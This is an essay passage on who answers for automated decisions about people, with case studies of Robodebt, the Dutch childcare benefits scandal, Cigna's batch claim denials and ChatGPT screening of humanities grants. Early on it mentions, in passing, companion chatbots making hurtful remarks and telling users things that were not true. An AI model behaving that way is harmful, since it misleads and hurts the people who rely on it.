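Several users felt guilty towards their chatbot. John, who tends to fall asleep early, was sorry not to have time to tell his companion about his day. Lisa, a student, felt bad about ordering ChatGPT to summarise an article because she wouldn't treat a friend like that. Users also felt anger. After her companion made a hurtful remark, Chloe asked whether it really saw her that way, although she could have pressed a button for a different reply.

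Forgiveness hardly came up. Sabrina said she was more forgiving of ChatGPT than of her husband when they forgot things, because ChatGPT's makers gave it a limited memory, whereas her husband forgets because he wasn't paying attention. De Ruiter points out that this is excusing, not forgiving, since Sabrina didn't think ChatGPT had wronged her. Another participant, Georgia, sometimes got angry when her companion told her things that weren't true, then reminded herself what kind of thing she was dealing with.

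Eleven volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is. A claimant, who depends on the benefits agent for money and can't switch to another, would probably feel less guilt and more anger. But if even people in love with a chatbot end up blaming its design, Amira seems unlikely to forgive the agent that refused her, and more likely to ask who designed it that way.

### Apologies, and an experiment nobody seems to have run

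Szanton et al. (2025) cite studies in which apologies between people restored trust, made people more willing to reconcile and led them to forgive, though with exceptions. Children respond to apologies in this way from the age of four or five.

There is much less evidence about machines. A review, *AI Apology* (2024), describes the research as "still in its infancy". In a newer experiment, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies from a chatbot that had made a factual error, invented something or shown bias. Some apologies were routine, some expressed empathy and some explained the mistake. Participants generally preferred the ones that explained, though someone can prefer one apology to another without forgiving anybody. The result is compatible with the argument in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that a chatbot can only apologise by rote, because an explanation is useful whether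 or not the apology is sincere.

Schmitt's master's thesis (2025) compared AI and human customer service agents, on the theory that customers might find a machine's neutrality calming. People felt less judged by the AI but were no more forgiving after the service failed. A single thesis is weak evidence, and a customer service failure is very different from being refused a benefit.

None of these studies involves a stand-in. For Amira, the important comparison is between an apology or explanation from Hale, who didn't refuse her, and one from the agent or from an official who did. No published experiment seems to test this, although one may exist, since research on apology is scattered across several fields. Studies of human apologies don't answer the question either, because they mostly concern people apologising for what they did themselves.

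The experiment would not be hard to design. Participants could write a short application for a bonus of a few pounds, which either a human assessor or an AI agent would really accept or refuse. Each person whose application failed would then get a message from one of four senders:

- the human assessor who refused it;
- the AI agent that refused it;
- a supervisor who wrote the agent's instructions, and who says that he didn't make the decision;
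- a supervisor who has since read the application and explains why he thinks the refusal should stand or not.

The researchers would need to measure the four demands separately. They could ask whether participants wanted to put further questions to the sender, whether they thought the refusal was justified, whom they blamed, and whom, if anyone, they forgave. With a single satisfaction rating, they would miss the most interesting possibility, that people accept a supervisor's explanation but have no idea what they would be forgiving him for. At the end, they should also ask participants who they think made the decision, because if the supervisor's apology worked only on those who had forgotten that he didn't refuse them, it would have worked by misleading them.

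The experiment should include both mistaken and correct refusals because, on Kiener's account, a stand-in has much more to answer for when the machine was wrong. If ratings varied as much as they did in the second robot-court experiment, the researchers would need about 550 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. With four senders and two kinds of refusal, there would be eight groups, requiring about 4,400 people whose applications had failed. Chen and Hermstrüwer's team recruited more people than that, but those participants only had to read a story.

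### Wanting a human to appeal to

In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 2,090 Americans about a computer program that would score job applicants and decide whom to hire, with no human involved. Bigman and colleagues report in their early manuscript that 75.5 per cent said they wouldn't want to apply for such a job. Only 27 of those 1,578 people gave bias or unfairness as their reason. Among the 498 who would apply, 43 per cent said that the program would be fairer or less biased than a person. So most of the people who were reluctant had other reasons, and proof that the program was fair wouldn't necessarily have changed their minds. The survey is old, though, and few respondents had ever dealt with a machine that could hold a conversation.

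Two British surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute covered appeals more directly. In 2022, the institutes asked about 4,000 people what would make them more comfortable with AI. Fifty-nine per cent chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision, nearly as many as chose laws and regulations. In the next survey, published in 2025, about two-thirds chose appeal procedures.

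Some people who want an appeal may only want a second chance at the right answer, and they might accept a better machine if it gave them one. Others may want a person who will listen and can explain the decision. The surveys combine both groups in one percentage. The survey questions were also about a human who hears an appeal, and who would therefore have to read the claim, unlike Hale with his thirty files a week.

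## What happened where automated systems decided about people

People wronged by automated systems have appealed, sued and given evidence to inquiries, so there is a record of whom they managed to question and what they heard. The record is skewed towards failures, because inquiries investigate disasters and journalists rarely write about benefits offices where the computer works well and staff answer the telephone. A few notorious cases can show how automation leaves people with nobody to ask, but not how often it does or whether offices without it do any better. The answers in these cases may also be better than most people would get, because a royal commission can compel a minister to attend, which a claimant can't do.

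### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought people should not have received. The tax office had employers' reports of what they paid each person, often as a single figure for the year, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings. If someone didn't explain a mismatch, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as their income.

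Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. If her employer had given the whole year as her period of work, the system would assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including the ones when she had truthfully declared no income. It could then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

The department had compared these records for years, but its staff had followed up only about 20,000 files a year. An officer would look through the file and contact the person and, if necessary, the employer, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which a law blog reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without involving an officer. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week.

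The burden of answering now fell on the recipients, who had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The debt notices didn't explain the sums. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the department had to hire short-term employees who lacked the expertise to deal with all the enquiries. Someone who got through might therefore reach an employee who hadn't made the decision and couldn't explain it.

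Yet there was a reason for every debt, because averaging was a fixed rule. Anyone who knew the rule could have told the student in two sentences why she had received a bill. The officials who adopted it were in a position to answer for nearly every debt it produced, as Parliament can answer for a voting age, but they had no good answer. In 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging.

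Some recipients reached a person who considered their case. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside some debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so the next recipient was unlikely to hear of them. Morrison and colleagues warned of this failure, in which people have a forum but what they say there doesn't reach whoever makes the policy.

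In 2019 a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court. The department could have defended averaging before a judge, but it recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. It therefore avoided having to justify itself to her.

### "Absolute responsibility"

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts.

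Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in May 2019, told the Royal Commission in 2023 that he took "absolute responsibility" for the scheme as part of cabinet solidarity, the convention that ministers defend whatever the cabinet has decided. This responsibility is rather like the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens proposed for generals, since a minister accepts it with the job. But Robert also complained that his department had held back legal advice for six weeks, and he took credit for requesting it (SBS News, *Former minister takes 'absolute responsibility', defends response to robodebt legal advice*, 2023). Renee Leon, the former head of the department, testified that he had dismissed the advice when she gave it to him, which he denied.

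Robert said in evidence that from July 2019, months before the scheme ended, he had a strong personal view that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, yet he went on defending the scheme in the media because it was government policy. Anyone who asked him for a justification in those months got reasons he doubted. He was named, available and politically accountable, and he had the power to press for change, but he still wasn't giving people his own reasons, and a stand-in can fail in this way even if he understands the decision perfectly.

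Scott Morrison approved development of the scheme as a minister in 2015. In June 2020, as prime minister, he apologised in parliament for any hurt or harm in the way the government had dealt with the issue. His wording left open whether the scheme itself was wrong. In *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript*, Shorten, a minister in the next government, was still calling on Morrison's side to join "a full-throated apology".

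The attempt to establish fault took even longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its investigation of the scheme in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison, and attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison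 conduct* (2026). The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2026) called it devastating for the victims.

Both findings of corruption concern what one official told another, not a judgment about any recipient, because hardly anyone made such judgments under Robodebt. A woman who wanted to blame somebody for deciding that she owed A$4,000 could blame Withnell for helping to get the scheme approved, but he had probably never heard of her. The findings also show that a minister can answer for his officials' decisions only if they tell him the truth.

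The commission didn't refer either official for prosecution, partly because the key admissions they made to it are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. Investigators can get franker answers when people know that prosecutors can't use what they say, but a victim who wants both a full account and a conviction may get only one.

The answers still led to more compensation. A settlement of A$112 million in 2021 had not accounted for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026, about seven years after the government stopped using income averaging, a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, or an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

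### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human officials did more of the deciding in the Netherlands. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it often demanded full repayment because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but got no information from the system about why they had scored so highly. The official might then ask a mother for more evidence without being able to tell her what the problem was.

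Unlike Hale in his original job, these reviewers had a file and real authority over the claim. They did not know why the model had flagged a claim, but the score itself gave them a reason to suspect something. The main cause of the harm, however, was not the model but officials' decision to treat small mistakes as grounds for reclaiming everything. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019. Thousands of parents were ruined even though people, including judges, decided their cases. Some who later asked for their files received pages that the authority had almost completely blacked out.

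A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that innocent people had been treated as criminals. He stayed on as caretaker, won the election in March and formed another government. The resignation was a brief sanction, but a mother couldn't learn from it why an official had refused to believe her. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, which many needed more urgently than an explanation.

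In 2021 the administrative court apologised too. Its judges had decided individual parents' appeals, so they could regret those judgments, while the ministers could regret the policy and their failure to stop it sooner. A parent who had lost in that court could forgive the judges for what they had decided about her. No Robodebt recipient could forgive the officials who approved averaging in the same way.

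### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his insurance plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". One of Cigna's doctors had signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

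A Cigna program compared each procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two didn't match, the claim went into a batch for a company doctor to reject. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Hale's 72 seconds would be sixty times that average. A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting fifty claims took ten seconds.

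Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the practice as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

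Muney's defence would be reasonable if Cigna's letters had given patients the same explanation. The list was a fixed rule, like averaging, and Cigna had chosen what went on it. In 2014, for example, it added a test for nerve damage after its staff estimated that doing so would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year, save about $2.4 million and create a "negative customer experience". Somebody could have answered to patients for that choice. But van Terheyden's letter said "not medically necessary" above a doctor's signature, which implied that a doctor had made a judgment about him. Many states require company doctors to review such refusals, so if Cigna had written that the list decided his claim, it might have been admitting that it had broken the law.

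Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The reason was a bad one, since he could hardly document a deficiency without a test, but it gave him something to argue against. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the test. He never got an explanation from the first doctor, who had signed the original letter.

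Patients later sued Cigna in California. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, but allowed other claims to proceed. One was that Cigna had broken the terms of its own plans, under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary. That claim depends on whether someone who signs without looking has made a decision, which is much the same question that Hale's reviews raise.

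### How often reviewers disagree

ProPublica counted denials, so its figures don't show how often a Cigna doctor rejected the program's advice. A rate is available for Poland, where job centres used a program from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. A questionnaire that sorts people into three groups is unlikely to be accurate enough to explain so few changes.

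Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score, the caller's report and the family's records to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores, and nobody had told the staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is good evidence that people can review a machine's advice properly when they have other information to judge by.

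Letting people overrule an algorithm doesn't always improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of the American judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled its bail recommendations. A defendant in such a case was judged by a person, but probably received a worse decision.

Appeals provide another, rougher measure. ProPublica reported that members of Congress, in a letter questioning Cigna, cited a reversal rate of about 80 per cent for a different kind of refusal, where a patient asks for approval before treatment. People with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that four in five of all refusals were wrong. PBS News Hour reports that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. Cigna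 expected appeals against 5 per cent of the denials its program produced. If a company relies on appeals to provide human judgment, very few people will receive it.

### Crumple zones and laundered decisions

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish noticed that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. More of the commentary afterwards concerned the pilots' errors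 than the automation that had left them so unprepared.

A person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may still be at fault. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. It was fair to blame the driver for looking away, but her inattention did not fully explain the death.

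Robodebt fits Elish's pattern only for its lowest-ranking staff. Temporary phone staff must have faced much anger over debts they hadn't raised, but the inquiries pursued ministers and senior officials. The Cigna doctors fit the pattern more closely. Their names were on the letters, Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, and two of them told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients. But they were well-paid professionals with a duty to examine claims, so they had more to answer for than an official who needs his salary and doesn't know what is in the files.

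An organisation can also shift blame in this way on purpose. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their first example, which involves no computer, a business owner wants to replace her older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend it, follows his recommendation, and points to his report when the employees object.

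Rubel and his colleagues say that someone launders her agency if she has the authority to do something, hands practical authority over it to another person or process, credits that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, and thereby obscures her own authority. They think the Houston school district did this when it used a program's scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. The district praised the program as rigorous and reliable. But measuring how much pupils have learned doesn't show how much of that learning was due to the teacher, and the district itself chose to dismiss people on the basis of the scores.

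In a better-known case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the judge consulted COMPAS, a secret commercial formula, before sentencing him. Rubel and colleagues think this wronged Loomis even if he would have got the same sentence anyway, because he couldn't find out how the formula had assessed him and so couldn't argue with it. But they don't think the judge laundered his responsibility through COMPAS. He also gave his own reasons, including Loomis's record under supervision, and the state's supreme court held that a score may not determine a sentence. The sentence therefore remained the judge's and he could answer for it, although Loomis had no one who could answer for the score.

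Robodebt is a doubtful case of laundering by computer, since ministers boasted of the scheme and said they were recovering taxpayers' money. They did something similar to laundering with the Ombudsman's report of April 2017. The department had contributed a good deal to the report, which concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited it to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful. This doesn't meet the second condition, because the Ombudsman had no power to raise debts, but his role was much like that of the business owner's consultant.

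Cigna seems to have reversed the usual arrangement, in which an institution points to a machine to hide a human choice, as the school district did. Cigna's letters pointed to a doctor and hid the machine, along with the executives who had written its list. The doctor's signature made the refusal look like a medical judgment, much as a computer makes a decision look neutral. A benefits department that prints an official's name on an AI agent's decisions does the same, and the surveys on brief human review suggest that this would reassure the public.

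### Language models and newer systems

None of these systems could hold a conversation. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described Robodebt as a set of business rules that could not go beyond specific, defined actions. An AI agent might have noticed that a student's earnings stopped in June, asked her about it and dropped the debt. But its mistakes would have been harder to correct. A court could free 381,000 people with one ruling against income averaging. If an agent had weighed each file separately, there might have been no single rule to strike down, and a lawyer would have had to show what went wrong file by file or find a pattern in the results.

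Robodebt's savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and so did Cigna's. A department that buys an agent to save money has the same reason to discourage people from asking to speak to an official, and a pleasant chat window would do this more effectively than not listing a telephone number.

Few cases of language models deciding about people are well documented so far. One of the clearest concerns research grants. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American public body, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Court filings by scholarly organisations show that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion. They told it to start with yes or no and keep its answer under 120 characters. The letters to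 the grant holders carried the acting chairman's name.

People wrote the question and drew up the final list, and ChatGPT wasn't acting as an agent here. But if they relied on its "yes" without reading the application, nobody had judged whether that scholar's project fitted the description. The lawsuit let the grant holders' lawyers question the staff under oath. One staff member said he didn't regret that people had lost income, because reducing the deficit mattered more. A grant holder could certainly resent that defense of the policy, but she couldn't learn from it why a sentence about her project counted as a "yes".

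Australia may be repeating part of its experience with the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and that independent experts have access to its rules. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes automated assessments in which a reviewer, even at the appeals tribunal, can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again. The article is plainly hostile to the system, which may be a set of fixed rules, as Robodebt was. If this description is right, a claimant can reach a person who will listen to her and may agree with everything she says but has no power to grant her claim.

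AI agents also affect people who have never applied for anything. If a manager's agent cancels a colleague's booking or changes her record, the colleague may not know that an agent did it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, and found that 30 clearly acknowledged effects on such third parties. The documents rarely described any procedure for notifying these people or letting them challenge the agent's actions. One person did most of the coding, and the sample wasn't random. Developers may also have procedures they don't publish, but those are of little use to someone who has never heard of the agent.

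### The answers people want

A team at the University of Edinburgh that included Vallor and Vierkant asked what answers people need from autonomous systems in health, finance and government. For *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues interviewed 13 people, including clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers, and held four focus groups of eight, one with members of the public. The researchers call their findings tentative. Most participants were closer to Hale's position than to Amira's.

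Participants wanted to know how a system works and why it produced a result. They also asked who else relied on it, especially in health, where a patient might want to know whether her own doctor often used the system and whether it had served patients like her. This question is easy to overlook in a debate about reasons, but a patient who asks it may be looking for someone she trusts to vouch for the machine. When little was at stake, unlike when a disability benefit is refused, participants would accept answers from the system itself if they were concise, allowed follow-up questions, and were either accurate or made clear how accurate they could be.

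Organisations recognised that they should provide answers, but their ideas about which answers to give came from experience without autonomous systems. Hatherall and colleagues are designing a software "mediator" to connect users with the people and organisations who can answer for a system, and they hope it will make replies quicker and more consistent. The mediator might have spared Robodebt recipients weeks of searching for somebody to ask, but it could not have made the department provide someone willing to admit that the debts had no legal basis.
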